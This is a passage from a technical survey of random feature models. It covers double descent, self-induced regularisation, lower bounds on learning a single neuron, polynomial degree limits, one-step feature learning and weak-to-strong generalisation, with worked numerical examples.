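The simplest case has many more features than samples. Let p/d tend to infinity after the proportional limit, so that the kernel K replaces the random features. Two independent inputs are nearly at right angles, with cos θ of order 1/√d. In the kernel table K_n, the linear part of the activation therefore contributes μ1²⟨x_i, x_j⟩/d off the diagonal, while the nonlinear part contributes only terms of order 1/d. On the diagonal θ = 0, and the nonlinear part contributes its full μ*². Leaving aside the constant μ0²,

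K_n ≈ μ1²XXᵀ/d + μ*²I,

where the rows of X are the inputs. Since the kernel predictor inverts K_n + κI, kernel regression with penalty κ = λ/p is nearly the same as linear ridge regression with penalty κ + μ*². The nonlinearity of the activation, which seems to make the model more flexible, acts as a ridge penalty, and the penalty remains when κ tends to zero. Mei and Montanari named this effect self-induced regularisation. They caution that the argument is only essentially correct for very wide models, because with p of order d the off-diagonal entries fluctuate too much to ignore.

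A model with an effective ridge penalty can still fit noisy labels exactly. *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (Misiakiewicz and Montanari, 2023) describes the fitted function as the sum of a smooth part, which is the ridge fit, and a spiky part, which makes up the difference between the ridge fit and the label at each training input. The spikes are so narrow that a new input almost never falls within one.

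The size of the resulting error follows from a general formula for ridge regression in Misiakiewicz and Montanari. Ridge regression on n random samples behaves like ridge regression with the exact covariance matrix Σ of the features, but with a larger penalty λ* and more noise. If the squared error is averaged over the samples and the penalty is λ, then λ* solves

n(1 − λ/λ*) = Tr(Σ(Σ + λ*I)⁻¹).

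In the present case there are d directions, each with variance μ1²/d, and the averaged penalty is μ*²/n. Setting λ* = k/d gives

n/d − μ*²/k = μ1²/(μ1² + k).

Take the ReLU, with μ1² = 0.25 and μ*² = 0.0908, and three samples per dimension. Multiplying out the fractions leaves the quadratic 3k² + 0.4092k − 0.0227 = 0, whose positive root is k = 0.0424. The fit then shrinks the linear coefficients by the fraction

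k/(μ1² + k) = 0.0424/0.2924 = 0.145.

If the sample covariance of the inputs equalled its expectation, the shrinkage would be 0.108. The randomness of the sample accounts for the rest. For a noiseless linear target of unit size, the formula for the bias gives

error = (k/(μ1² + k))² / (1 − (μ1²/(μ1² + k))²/3) = 0.0210/0.7563 ≈ 0.028.

Ordinary linear regression would make no error here, since 3d exact equations determine d coefficients. An infinitely wide random ReLU layer is therefore worse than no layer when the target is linear and the labels are exact. With label noise of variance τ², the wide model's error becomes 0.028 + 0.322τ², against 0.5τ² for linear regression, so the random features model is more accurate once τ² exceeds about 0.16.

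*Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models trained in the lazy high-dimensional* (2026) finds self-induced regularisation outside regression, in diffusion models, which generate data by learning to remove noise. With n of order d and moderate training times, the kernel's nonlinearity again only adds regularisation. This regularisation acts on the model's output at each training example, averaged over the noise added to that example, so it is not a plain ridge penalty.

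### The curve with finitely many features

With a finite number of features, the ridgeless formula is much shorter than the general one. Let k solve the equation above with n/d replaced by the smaller of n/d and p/d, and write q = k/(μ1² + k). For p < n,

B = q·n/(n − p) and V = p/(n − p).

For p > n,

B = B_∞ + q·n/(p − n) and V = V_∞ + n/(p − n),

where B_∞ and V_∞ are the values at infinite width, 0.028 and 0.322 in the example. For the ReLU with n = 3d this gives the following curve.

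| Features per sample, p/n | B (multiplies F1²) | V (multiplies F*² + τ²) |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 1/2 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| 2/3 | 0.68 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 1.63 | 9.00 |
| 1 | infinite | infinite |
| 1.1 | 1.48 | 10.3 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 1.32 |
| 10 | 0.044 | 0.43 |
| infinite | 0.028 | 0.32 |

Without noise, the test error is the B column, which shows double descent. It falls to a minimum of 0.62 at about p = n/2, rises to infinity at p = n, and then falls again, dropping below the first minimum by about p = 1.25n. Mei and Montanari prove that B and V both diverge at p = n and decrease strictly for p > n, for every n/d and every ratio μ1/μ*. Their simulations with 100-dimensional inputs follow the predicted curves closely.

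The peak in the bias was new. In linear regression on Gaussian inputs, the simplest model with double descent, the peak comes entirely from the variance, so it disappears when the labels are exact. Random features behave differently because they cannot fully represent even a linear target. For p < n, q is the share of the linear target that p features miss even with unlimited data. This missed part acts like label noise in least squares, where noise of variance v adds v·p/(n − p) to the error. The total is therefore q + q·p/(n − p) = q·n/(n − p). Just above the threshold, the model can fit the labels exactly, but only with very large coefficients. The nonlinear parts of the features then cancel at the training inputs but not at a new one.

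Mei and Montanari also derived the limit of the coefficient vector's squared length. The scaled quantity (p/d)‖â‖² rises up to p = n, then falls and levels off. By this measure the fitted function becomes simpler as the model grows past p = n, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to the second descent.

### When a penalty helps

A positive penalty λ flattens the peak by keeping the coefficients small. Mei and Montanari plotted the exact formula for n = 10d at a high and a low signal-to-noise ratio. The peak shrinks as λ grows, and if λ is tuned to its best value for each p, the error falls steadily with p and there is no peak. The lowest error over both λ and p always occurs as p/n goes to infinity. They read these findings off the plots and did not prove them for all parameter values. Misiakiewicz and Montanari find that the peak disappears in the same way in a related linear model,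 and conclude that double descent results from too little regularisation.

In the wide limit, the best penalty is positive when the signal-to-noise ratio ρ = F1²/(F*² + τ²) is below a critical value ρ*, and tends to zero when ρ is above it. (The printed proposition reverses these inequalities, but the surrounding text and the formulas are consistent with the order given here.) The published expression for ρ* is complicated, but it simplifies to μ1²/μ*², which is about 2.75 for the ReLU and does not depend on n/d.

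Self-induced regularisation explains the best value of κ. In the equivalent linear problem, the ideal total penalty is μ1²/ρ, the usual noise-to-signal ratio in these units. The activation already supplies μ*², so the best κ is μ1²/ρ − μ*² if that is positive and zero otherwise. Interpolation is therefore optimal in this model only when the activation already supplies at least the ideal penalty. For a ReLU model at ρ = 1/5, the best added penalty is about 1.16. At ρ = 5, the ideal total is 0.05, less than the 0.091 already present, so any added penalty increases the test error.

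### What the theorem does not cover

The theorem keeps λ/d positive while d grows, and only afterwards lets it shrink. A program that computes the shortest exact solution takes the limits in the other order, with λ = 0 at a finite d. Mei and Montanari conjecture that the answer is the same but do not prove it, so strictly their curve describes near-interpolators. Misiakiewicz and Montanari give a theorem that allows λ = 0 in the polynomial regime, where n and p grow like powers of d. It requires n and p to differ by at least a factor of d^δ for some δ > 0, which excludes the neighbourhood of the peak.

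A more serious restriction is that, in the proportional regime, a random feature network learns only the linear part of the target. Even with a nonlinear activation, it learns no more than ridge regression on the raw inputs could. The nonlinear part of the target adds its full variance, F*², to the error and also acts as extra label noise through V. The F*² term remains even if n/d and p/d both tend to infinity after the proportional limit. In Misiakiewicz and Montanari, even an infinitely wide model given d^1.99 samples fits only the linear component.

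Mei and Montanari show that a linear model with suitably chosen Gaussian features has the same limiting error as the random feature model. This equivalence makes the formula easier to extend, and later work has derived formulas that do not require the ratios n/d and p/d to stay fixed.

### Stopping the training early

The ridgeless limit describes gradient descent after unlimited training. Bodin and Macris (2021), in *Model, sample, and epoch-wise descents*, computed the error at every earlier time. They assumed Gaussian inputs and weights and a noisy linear target, and trained by gradient flow, which is the limit of gradient descent with infinitesimal steps. With no penalty and all coefficients starting at zero, the coefficient along an eigenvector of ZᵀZ/p with eigenvalue ω reaches a fraction 1 − exp(−tω) of its final value by time t. Near p = n some eigenvalues are tiny. The final coefficients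 along those eigenvectors are huge and cause the peak, but training takes a time of order 1/ω to reach them.

The peak therefore appears late in training. In an example with n = 3d and values of μ1 and μ* close to those of the ReLU, the error near p = n dips between times 1 and 10, then rises to a tall peak by time 10¹⁰. Stopping at the dip gives a lower error than training to the end. For p much larger than n, the test error falls in two steps separated by a long plateau, and the second step comes long after the training error has levelled off.

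With noisier labels, large initial coefficients and p = 2n, the test error can fall, rise and fall again during a single run. Bodin and Macris compare this long, low bump to one seen in experiments on deep networks, which also spreads over a logarithmic time scale. They track a third descent too, which can appear when the linear part of the activation is much stronger than the rest. The error as a function of n can then peak at n = d as well as at n = p, and the peak at n = d seems to form first.

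These formulas are less rigorously justified than the theorem for ridge regression. Bodin and Macris assume that the relevant random quantities concentrate and that Gaussian noise can replace the nonlinear part of the features, and they support both assumptions with simulations.

### One pass of stochastic gradient descent

In practice, training uses a few examples at a time. Liu, Suykens and Cevher (2021) studied stochastic gradient descent that uses each of the n samples once and averages the coefficients over all steps, in *On the Double Descent of Random Features Models Trained with SGD*. They drop the spherical assumption and instead assume Gaussian weights, a Lipschitz activation, and inputs with a squared length of order d, a bounded covariance and tails that are not too heavy. They measure the error against the best predictor that the given features allow, which they assume has a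 bounded norm.

For a constant step size, the bias is at most of order 1/n, whatever the number of features. The variance is at most of order τ²p/n when p ≤ n and τ²(1 + n/p) when p > n. The variance bound rises until p = n and then falls, and Liu and colleagues take this as an explanation of double descent. But it is an upper bound with unspecified constants, and it stays finite at p = n, so the true error could lie below it and have no peak. The bias bound does not contradict the infinite bias in the exact curve, because a single pass never solves the badly conditioned equations at p = n, and the error measure leaves out whatever the features cannot represent.

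Liu and colleagues also ran an experiment on images of handwritten threes and sevens, with n = 600, d = 784 and random cosine and sine features. The test error peaked when the number of features equalled the number of samples, both for the shortest exact solution and for stochastic gradient descent, which did slightly worse. They started the descent close to the shortest exact solution, with some noise added, because one pass is too short to reach it from far away. The peak for stochastic gradient descent may therefore come from the starting point.

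## The case against: what a fixed random layer cannot learn

Random features learn only the linear part of the target when n and p are proportional to d, which is also evidence against the model. More features and more data help, but slowly, and some targets need a number of features exponential in d. Yehudai and Shamir found that a single ReLU neuron, one of the simplest functions that a trained network can learn, is such a target.

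### One neuron, exponentially many features

Random features have a milder form of this difficulty even with a linear target. Let the target be ⟨u, x⟩ with u of length 1, let the inputs be standard Gaussian, and let the activation be the identity. Every combination of the features ⟨w_j, x⟩ then has the form ⟨v, x⟩, where v lies in the span of the p random weight vectors, and its test error is ‖u − v‖². A random p-dimensional subspace captures on average a fraction p/d of the squared length of u, so the best possible error averages 1 − p/d, which falls to zero when p = d. Yehudai and Shamir prove that when p ≤ d/2 this error is at least 1/4, except with a probability exponentially small in d. For a nonlinear neuron, the features have to cover a far larger space.

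Their main theorem concerns the target max(0, ⟨u, x⟩ + b) on standard Gaussian inputs, where u has length d³. For a suitable bias b, of size at most 6d⁴ + 1, and for every u of that length, a random feature model with a test error of at most 1/50 must satisfy

p · max|a_j| ≥ exp(cd)/(200d⁴),

with probability exponentially close to 1 over the random first layer. Here c is a positive constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. (The paper's introduction gives the length of u as d², but the theorem and its proof use d³.) The features can be any functions of a random projection of the input, including the outputs of deep random networks, as long as their mean squares are not too large. A companion theorem drops even this structure and covers kernels and the features of lazy training, but it only shows that some direction u is hard, not that all are.

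The proof starts from a function that oscillates quickly. Let ψ be a triangle wave that rises and falls between −1 and 1 with period 4, and consider the functions ψ(⟨v, x⟩) for vectors v of length d. Two such waves are almost uncorrelated unless their vectors nearly coincide or point in nearly opposite directions. With a sine in place of the triangle wave, the correlation has a simple formula:

E[sin⟨v, x⟩ sin⟨v′, x⟩] = ½exp(−‖v − v′‖²/2) − ½exp(−‖v + v′‖²/2).

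Two random vectors of length d are nearly perpendicular, so both squared distances are about 2d² and both exponentials are about exp(−d²). Pairs close enough to have a noticeable correlation are exponentially rare.

Now fix a function h, such as one of the random features, before choosing v. If N functions are uncorrelated and each has mean square 1, their squared correlations with h add up to at most E[h²], so the average is at most E[h²]/N. The rotated waves behave like a family of exponentially many uncorrelated functions. Yehudai and Shamir bound the average squared correlation between h and a randomly rotated wave by 20E[h²]exp(−cd). (The constant c can differ from line to line.) Since the wave itself has a mean square of at least 1/6, expanding the square gives

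E(Σ a_j h_j(x) − ψ(⟨v, x⟩))² ≥ 1/6 − 2p · max|a_j| · exp(−cd).

An error well below 1/6 therefore requires either exponentially many features or exponentially large coefficients.

To extend the hardness result from the wave to a single neuron, Yehudai and Shamir write the wave, over the range that matters, as a sum of about 6d² ReLUs of ⟨v, x⟩ with different biases and coefficients no larger than 2, minus a constant. If random features could fit each of these ReLUs accurately with moderate coefficients, the sum of those fits would fit the wave. Since the wave is hard to fit, at least one of the ReLUs must be too. The distributions of the inputs and the random weights are the same in every direction, so a neuron that is hard to fit for one direction of v is hard to fit for all of them.

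### The large weight and the coefficient bound

The weight length of d³ comes from the last step. Adding up 6d² fits can multiply the squared error by a factor of order d⁴, so the argument only rules out fitting a neuron of weight length d to a squared error of order 1/d⁴. Multiplying the weight and bias by d² multiplies the output by d² and the squared error by d⁴, so the error bound becomes a constant for a neuron of weight length d³.

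An error of 1/50 is thus a much stricter requirement than it seems. In 100 dimensions, a neuron with weight length d³ and a bias near zero has a variance of about 3.4 × 10¹¹. An error of 1/50 is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁴ of that variance, so a random feature model that explained 99 per cent of the variance would still count as a failure.

How the cost depends on accuracy is the subject of Hsu, Sanford and colleagues (2021), in *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs*. They take inputs uniform on the cube [−1, 1]^d, ReLU features with random biases, and targets with Lipschitz constant L. To reach a root-mean-square error of ε on the hardest such target, the number of features must be

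exp(min{(L²/ε²) log(dε²/L² + 2), d log(L²/(ε²d) + 2)}),

up to a constant factor in the exponent. If L/ε stays fixed as d grows, this is a power of d. It becomes exponential in d once L²/ε² is of order d. A neuron with a weight of length 1 has L = 1, so polynomially many random features can fit it to any fixed accuracy. The exponential cost appears only if the weight or the required accuracy grows with d. But the power of d is itself of order L²/ε², which is 100 for L = 1 and ε = 0.1, so "polynomial" can still mean unaffordable.

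The bound on the coefficients is a less serious limitation. Yehudai and Shamir's theorem does not rule out a model with few features and exponentially large coefficients, which they regard as generally impossible to train efficiently. They conjectured that the bound was unnecessary, and Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020), in *Approximate is Good Enough*, removed it by counting dimensions instead of bounding correlations. The space spanned by p features has at most p dimensions, whatever the coefficients. For N uncorrelated targets with mean square 1, the squared lengths of their projections onto this space add up to at most p, so the average squared error over the targets is at least 1 − p/N. If N is exponential in d, p must also be exponential in d to make this error small.

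The same counting argument applies to the sample size. A kernel predictor trained on n samples is a linear combination of the n functions K(x_i, x), so its average error over the N targets is at least 1 − n/N. Letting the width go to infinity removes the limit set by p but not the one set by n.

Yehudai and Shamir's conclusion that random features cannot explain why networks learn also depends on gradient descent being able to learn the hard neuron. For this, they rely on earlier proofs that gradient descent can learn a single neuron from Gaussian inputs. Those proofs usually leave out the bias, which the hard target needs, but Yehudai and Shamir do not expect adding it to be a real obstacle.

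Yehudai and Shamir also apply their guarantee for stochastic gradient descent to polynomials with bounded degree and coefficients, which random features with a smooth activation can represent. The width their guarantee requires grows like (12d)^(12k²) for polynomials of degree k in d dimensions, which is around 10¹⁰⁰ neurons for quadratics in ten dimensions. Low-degree polynomials actually need far fewer neurons, so the result shows how loose worst-case bounds can be.

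### The degree limit

*Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) shows how the number of random features, p, limits what the model can fit when inputs are uniform on a sphere of radius √d and weight vectors are uniform on the unit sphere. If data are unlimited and p lies between d^(k+δ) and d^(k+1−δ) for some small positive δ, then as d grows the best possible random feature model fits only the part of the target that is a polynomial of degree at most k. Its error tends to the mean square of the remainder. The result holds for any fixed target, so it does not depend on large weights or a worst-case target.

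On the sphere in d dimensions, there are about d^k/k! independent polynomials of degree k that are uncorrelated with all polynomials of lower degree. Neither the inputs nor the weights have a preferred direction, so a random feature spreads its degree-k part evenly over all of these polynomials. A model with far fewer than d^k features can therefore reproduce only a negligible share of a typical degree-k polynomial.

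To find how sample size limits learning, Ghorbani and colleagues let p go to infinity and reuse the same theorem, since the kernel predictor Σ α_i K(x_i, x) is in effect a random feature model whose weight vectors are the training inputs. With n between d^k and d^(k+1), no kernel that depends only on the angle between inputs can learn more than the degree-k part, and kernel ridge regression learns all of that part. These kernels include the neural tangent kernel of a fully connected network of any depth with Gaussian initial weights. A lazily trained network in 1,000 dimensions would therefore need on the order of a billion samples to learn x_1³ − 3x_1, even though this function depends on a single coordinate.

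In practice, n and p are both finite. Mei, Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2021) proved in *Generalization error of random features and kernel methods* that the smaller of the two then determines the degree of polynomial the model can learn, provided they differ by a factor that grows as a power of d. Once p exceeds n by such a factor, adding features barely changes the error. Their theorem covers inputs on the sphere and on the hypercube, where every coordinate is ±1.

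The table shows these results for d = 1,000. The last column gives the share of variance that the model misses when the target is a ReLU neuron with a weight vector of length 1, calculated from the Hermite coefficients of the ReLU.

| Smaller of n and p | Highest degree fitted | Independent polynomials of that degree | Variance missed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10³ to 10⁶ | 1 | 1,000 | 26.7 |
| 10⁶ to 10⁹ | 2 | 500,499 | 3.3 |
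| 10⁹ to 10¹² | 3 | 167,166,000 | 3.3 |
| 10¹² to 10¹⁵ | 4 | about 4.2 × 10¹⁰ | 1.4 |

At a finite dimension the steps are gradual, and they are probably closer to the counts in the third column than to exact powers of 1,000. The cubic step brings no improvement because a ReLU is the sum of a linear function and an even function, so it has no cubic part. For the same reason, plain ReLU features without a bias cannot fit cubic terms in other targets, and Ghorbani and colleagues use the shifted version max(0, u − 0.5) in their experiments.

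By this measure, a few million random features and samples explain almost 97 per cent of a single neuron's variance. But to miss less than 1 per cent, the model must fit the part of degree 6, which takes around 10¹⁵ features even on the more generous count d⁶/6!. The neuron itself has 1,000 weights, and Ghorbani and colleagues cite a proof that gradient descent on a single neuron learns them efficiently.

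Ghorbani and colleagues also tested small cases, with 20 to 100 dimensions, where the target was the sum of the first d/2 squared coordinates minus the sum of the other squared coordinates. Random features did no better than predicting a constant. The derivative features of lazy training did learn this function, because there are d of them per neuron, which raises the attainable degree by one. But these features failed on the cubic target Σ(x_i³ − 3x_i). A network whose weight vectors pointed along the coordinate axes fitted the cubic much better, but the researchers chose those directions using their knowledge of the target. The experiment therefore shows that a good first layer exists, but it doesn't show that training would find it.

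The degree limit is consistent with Rudi and Rosasco's guarantee that about √n log n features are enough. Their theorem assumes that the target has a bounded norm in the kernel's function space, and the error bound grows with that norm. A degree-k component has a squared norm of order d^k in that space, because the kernel spreads a fixed amount of variance over about d^k/k! functions. The bound is therefore informative only when √n is larger than order d^k, in which case √n log n is also larger than d^k.

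The assumption that the inputs are distributed uniformly on a sphere is more serious. Such data vary equally in all d directions. Ghorbani and colleagues suggest that if the inputs lay close to a subspace of much lower dimension, that dimension might replace d. With 30 dimensions instead of 1,000, the quadratic part would need roughly a thousand samples instead of a million.

### One gradient step on the first layer

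The results so far compare random features with a network that already has a good first layer. In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of Feature Learning*, Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues (2022) studied how close a single step of gradient descent gets to such a layer. They return to the proportional regime and use the two-layer network from the lazy-training argument, with its output divided by √p. The inputs are standard Gaussian, and the activation is smooth with μ0 = 0 and μ1 ≠ 0. Initially, the coefficients a_j and the entries of each w_j are independent, centred Gaussians with variances 1/p and 1/d respectively. They hold the a_j fixed, take one gradient step on the w_j using n samples, and then refit the output layer by ridge regression on n fresh samples. Using fresh samples keeps the new features independent of the regression data, which simplifies the analysis.

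For the loss (1/2n)Σ(y_i − f(x_i))², the direction of steepest descent for w_j is

(a_j/√p) · (1/n) Σ (y_i − f(x_i)) σ′(⟨w_j, x_i⟩) x_i.

The initial output f(x_i) is only of order 1/√p, so the residual is almost equal to the label y_i. Under a Gaussian input, σ′ has mean E[σ′(G)] = E[Gσ(G)] = μ1, by integration by parts. Replacing σ′ by its mean leaves

(μ1 a_j/√p) · g, with g = (1/n) Σ y_i x_i.

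Because the vector g is the same for every neuron, all the weight vectors move along one line, by amounts proportional to their coefficients a_j, and the matrix of updates has rank one. The fluctuations of σ′ around its mean push different neurons in different directions, so they do not accumulate. Ba and colleagues prove that the rank-one approximation has a relative error, measured by the largest singular value, of at most order (log n)²/√n.

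The line carries information about the target. Write the linear part of the target as m1⟨u, x⟩, with u of length 1. Then g has mean m1u, and sampling adds noise, so that for exact labels

‖g‖² ≈ m1² + m²d/n,

where m² is the mean square of the target. With n much larger than d, every neuron moves almost exactly along u or against it.

Whether the movement is visible in the weight matrix depends on the step size, which Ba and colleagues write as η√p to cancel the factor 1/√p in the gradient. The largest singular value of the initial matrix is about 1 + √(p/d). The squares of the a_j add up to about 1, so the update has a single nonzero singular value of size θ = ημ1‖g‖. If θ exceeds (p/d)^(1/4), one singular value of the updated matrix separates from the rest. Random matrix theorists call it a spike, and its singular vector is aligned with u. For smaller θ no singular value separates, and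 the leading singular vector is uninformative about u. When p = d, the squared cosine of the angle between the singular vector and u is

(m1²/‖g‖²)(1 − 1/θ²).

For example, suppose the activation is the error function erf, an S-shaped curve similar to tanh, and the target is erf(⟨u, x⟩), with n = 4d and p = d. The spike then appears at η ≈ 2.1. At η = 4 the squared cosine is 0.57, an angle of about 41 degrees.

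### Small and large steps

Even with a spike, the network may fail to learn a nonlinear function. If η stays constant as the network grows, each weight vector, of length about 1, moves by only about 1/√p. For an odd activation and a single-index target, one that depends on x only through ⟨u, x⟩, Ba and colleagues prove that the trained features still act in ridge regression like linear functions of the input plus independent noise. The test error therefore cannot fall below the mean square of the target's nonlinear part, so the network cannot beat the best linear model. This holds after any fixed number of such steps.

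In this limit, one small step always lowers the error if the activation and the target both have a linear part. The reduction is nonzero for every finite n/d and p/d, even when samples are few. It shrinks to zero as p/d grows, because very wide random layers already learn the linear part about as well as the sample allows.

Large steps have an η of order √p, and each weight vector then moves by an amount comparable to its own length. When n is much larger than d, the weighted sum in neuron j becomes approximately

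G_j + c_j z, with z = ⟨u, x⟩,

where G_j is the initial sum and c_j = ημ1m1a_j is of order 1. Averaging the features of many neurons that have the same value c of c_j removes the random G_j and leaves E[σ(G + cz)], a nonlinear function of z alone. For erf this average is erf(cz/√3), so neurons with c near √3 reproduce the target erf(z). Because the a_j are Gaussian, some neurons have a suitable c_j whatever the constant in η.

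Ba and colleagues turn this construction into a bound on the error. Let τ be the smallest value over c of

E(f*(z) − E_G[σ(G + cz)])²,

where f*(z) is the target and the inner expectation is over G only. If the activation is bounded, n/d is large enough and the penalty lies in a suitable range, the test error after one large step is at most

10τ + C(√(τd/n) + d/n)

for some constant C. In the same regime, random features and smooth kernels that depend only on the inner product or distance between inputs cannot get below the mean square of the nonlinear part. The trained features therefore beat all of them when 10τ is smaller than that mean square and there are enough samples per dimension. With erf as both activation and target, τ = 0 and the error is of order d/n. With tanh as both, the bound on τ is weaker but the trained features still win.

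The gain in the erf example is modest. The nonlinear part of the target contributes 0.040 of its total variance of 0.465, so a linear model already explains 91 per cent. The guarantee also excludes the ReLU, which is unbounded, and applies only to well-matched pairs of activation and target. A target such as z² − 1 has no linear part, so g contains only noise and the step does not move the neurons towards u. Ba and colleagues expect that learning a good representation generally takes more than one step, even for single-index targets.

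### Exact errors after a large step

Ba and colleagues gave only an upper bound for large steps. Cui, Pesce and colleagues (2024) derived an exact formula in *Asymptotics of feature learning in two-layer networks after one gradient-step*. They replaced the trained network with a "spiked" random feature model, whose first layer is a random matrix plus a rank-one term. The formula closely matches the original network's learning curves and confirms that the gradient step lets the network fit nonlinear functions along the direction of the gradient.

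Their derivation was heuristic. *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features* (2024) supplies a proof, which also justifies the spiked model when the gradient step uses a large batch. It also allows the initial output coefficients a_j to differ between neurons. Because c_j is proportional to a_j, every neuron moves by the same amount if all the a_j are equal, and averaging then yields a single function of z. If the a_j take several values, averaging yields several functions for the output layer to combine. The proof requires Gaussian data and only finitely many values of a_j, though the predictions are accurate in simulations of moderate size.

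These formulas use much of the same mathematics as random features, because after one step the first layer is still random apart from a single direction, and the output layer is still fitted by ridge regression. If the step is large, however, the Gaussian approximation that works for an untrained layer needs corrections.

### Learning under every data distribution

All these separations fix the input distribution in advance, and the proofs use its symmetry. Karchmer and Malach (2025), in *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent*, study learning without that restriction. They consider a class of target functions with values ±1 and a model with P trainable parameters, such as a neural network. If T steps of mini-batch stochastic gradient descent learn every target in the class accurately under every input distribution, then for most targets in the class,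 some linear combination of random features is also accurate, and the number of features is at most polynomial in T, P and 1/h. Here h is the precision to which the algorithm rounds its gradients, and "most" can refer to any probability distribution over the targets, provided it is chosen in advance.

The proof reverses Yehudai and Shamir's argument, which used a large family of nearly uncorrelated targets to show that random features fail. Karchmer and Malach show that a class which gradient descent can learn under every distribution contains no such large family. Each coordinate of a mini-batch gradient is an average over examples, known only to limited precision, and T steps provide TP such averages. Learning a class that contains N nearly uncorrelated targets takes at least on the order of Nh² averages, so N is at most of order TP/h².

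When N is small, random guessing is slightly informative. Draw a random function q from the class and one labelled example (x, f(x)), and predict the label of a new input z as q(z)q(x)f(x). This prediction uses q if q agrees with f at x, and the negative of q otherwise. On average it is right with probability at least 1/2 plus a term of order N^(−8). Boosting, the method behind the Adaboost algorithm that Rahimi and Recht used for comparison, combines many such weak predictors into an accurate one. This requires at most order N^24.01 features in total.

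The theorem provides only limited support for the random feature model. Its features are random members of the target class, not ReLUs with random weights, so it does not show that a network's own initial layer would be good enough. The polynomial is also enormous. With 1,000 steps, a million parameters and a precision of 0.1, TP/h² is 10¹¹, and its 24th power is 10²⁶⁴. Karchmer and Malach read the result mainly as a limit on gradient descent, which can learn little that random features could not represent if it has to work for every input distribution.

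The theorem depends on its precision condition, which requires the batch size times h² to be at least of order log(TP). This prevents the algorithm from reading single examples out of the gradient. When h is smaller than 1/8 of the inverse batch size, stochastic gradient descent can simulate other learning algorithms and learn parities under every distribution. A parity is the product of a chosen subset of ±1 bits. Any two different parities are uncorrelated when the bits are uniformly random, so a fixed set of features cannot approximate many of them. By Kamath and colleagues' bound, a random feature model needs more than 850 million features to reach a mean squared error of 0.2 on every parity of 30 bits.

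With ordinary precision, then, an advantage over random features has to come from structure in the data. The learnability proofs for a single neuron assume Gaussian inputs, and the one-step results also need the target to have a linear part under that distribution. The input distribution matters for parities too. Karchmer and Malach cite earlier work in which gradient descent has difficulty learning parities of uniformly random bits but learns them much more easily when the bits are biased. Suppose the bits are independent, each with mean 0.9, and the parity involves ten of them. The average product of the parity with one of its own bits is 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39, and with any other bit it is 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.31, so the vector g from the one-step analysis already distinguishes the relevant bits. Both averages are zero when the bits are unbiased.

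## The middle view: a test model for particular phenomena

Despite their limits, random feature models can be useful for studying a single effect if the effect occurs in the model and a formula shows what controls its size. Mei and Montanari's error curve meets both conditions for double descent. More recent work applies the same approach to student models that outperform their teachers, reliance on irrelevant features, and the recovery of training data from a fitted model.

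In *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, Oliveira and Paquette (2026) use a random feature model to study weak-to-strong generalisation because its width is a clear, single measure of its strength, and its error and training path have explicit formulas. They do not claim that large networks behave this way in general.

### A student that beats its teacher

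In 2023 Burns and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4 on labels from a much weaker GPT-2 model, and GPT-4 became more accurate than GPT-2. They called this weak-to-strong generalisation. Their experiment was a stand-in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* that weak-to-strong generalisation does not need pretraining. Pretraining is an obvious explanation for the effect in GPT-4, which may already have learned most of what the task required. But their teacher and student are both random feature models that start from zero, and they attribute the gain to the student's larger size alone.

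The teacher has p random features and trains on the true target f* with unlimited data, so its only source of error is its limited width. Scale the target to have mean square 1 and write ε for the teacher's error. The best fit with p features is the projection of f* onto their span, which means that

f_teacher = (1 − ε)f* + g,

where g is uncorrelated with f* and has mean square ε(1 − ε). The teacher therefore makes two kinds of error. It shrinks the target slightly, which costs only ε², and it adds an unrelated function g, which costs ε(1 − ε). For a teacher with an error of 0.01, g accounts for 99 per cent of the error. A student that kept the shrunken target and dropped g would have an error of 0.0001.

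The student has infinitely many features and is trained by gradient flow only on the teacher's predictions, f_teacher. It has no separate access to the two parts of f_teacher, but it learns them at different speeds. Gradient flow learns the component along each eigenfunction of the kernel K independently. Averaging an eigenfunction against K gives the same function multiplied by a number, its eigenvalue. By time t, the student has learned a fraction 1 − exp(−ψt) of the teacher's component along an eigenfunction with eigenvalue ψ. For inputs on a sphere of radius √d, the eigenfunctions are polynomials, and those of degree k have eigenvalues of order d^(−k) if the activation has a degree-k part. The student therefore learns the low-degree components first.

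For a target that is itself an eigenfunction, Oliveira and Paquette's formula for the student's error becomes

(ε + (1 − ε)exp(−ψt))² + ε(1 − ε)s(t),

where s(t) is the share of g that the student has copied by time t. At t = 0 the student predicts zero and the error is 1. As t grows without limit, s(t) tends to 1 and the error returns to ε, because the student ends up reproducing its teacher exactly. The gain exists only in between, so the student has to stop early.

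For a quadratic target and a ReLU teacher with p = d³ features, the teacher's error is of order 1/d. The student learns the target in time of order d² log d. Almost all of g consists of polynomials of degree 4 and above, which take time of order d⁴ or longer to learn. Stopping training at the earlier time gives the student an error of order 1/d², the square of the teacher's. Oliveira and Paquette prove the same quadratic gain for any target of a single degree k that the activation contains, whenever p = d^α with α > k. Their simulations of this example in 8, 16 and 28 dimensions follow the formula closely.

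However, the theorem is about the formula, and they assume that the true errors approach it. This assumption includes a version of Gaussian equivalence that they do not prove for the two-stage procedure. Medvedev and colleagues do not need this assumption, but their upper bound is weaker. For ReLU features, it implies that the student's error falls at least as fast as the teacher's error to the power 1.49 as the teacher widens. It shows a gain for a degree-k target only if the teacher's width is at least of order d^(2k), not just more than d^k.

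### The limit on the gain

A better stopping time cannot improve much on the square. Medvedev and colleagues proved that the student's error is always at least ¾ε², so a teacher with an error of 0.1 cannot produce a student with an error below 0.0075. The constant has a geometric explanation. Gradient flow from zero multiplies every component of the teacher's predictor by a factor between 0 and 1. The student must therefore lie inside the ball that has the line from zero to f_teacher as its diameter. The squared distance from f* to the nearest point of that ball is

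(√(1 + 3ε) − √(1 − ε))²/4,

which is close to ε² for small ε and equals exactly ¾ε² at its lowest relative to ε², when ε = 2/3.

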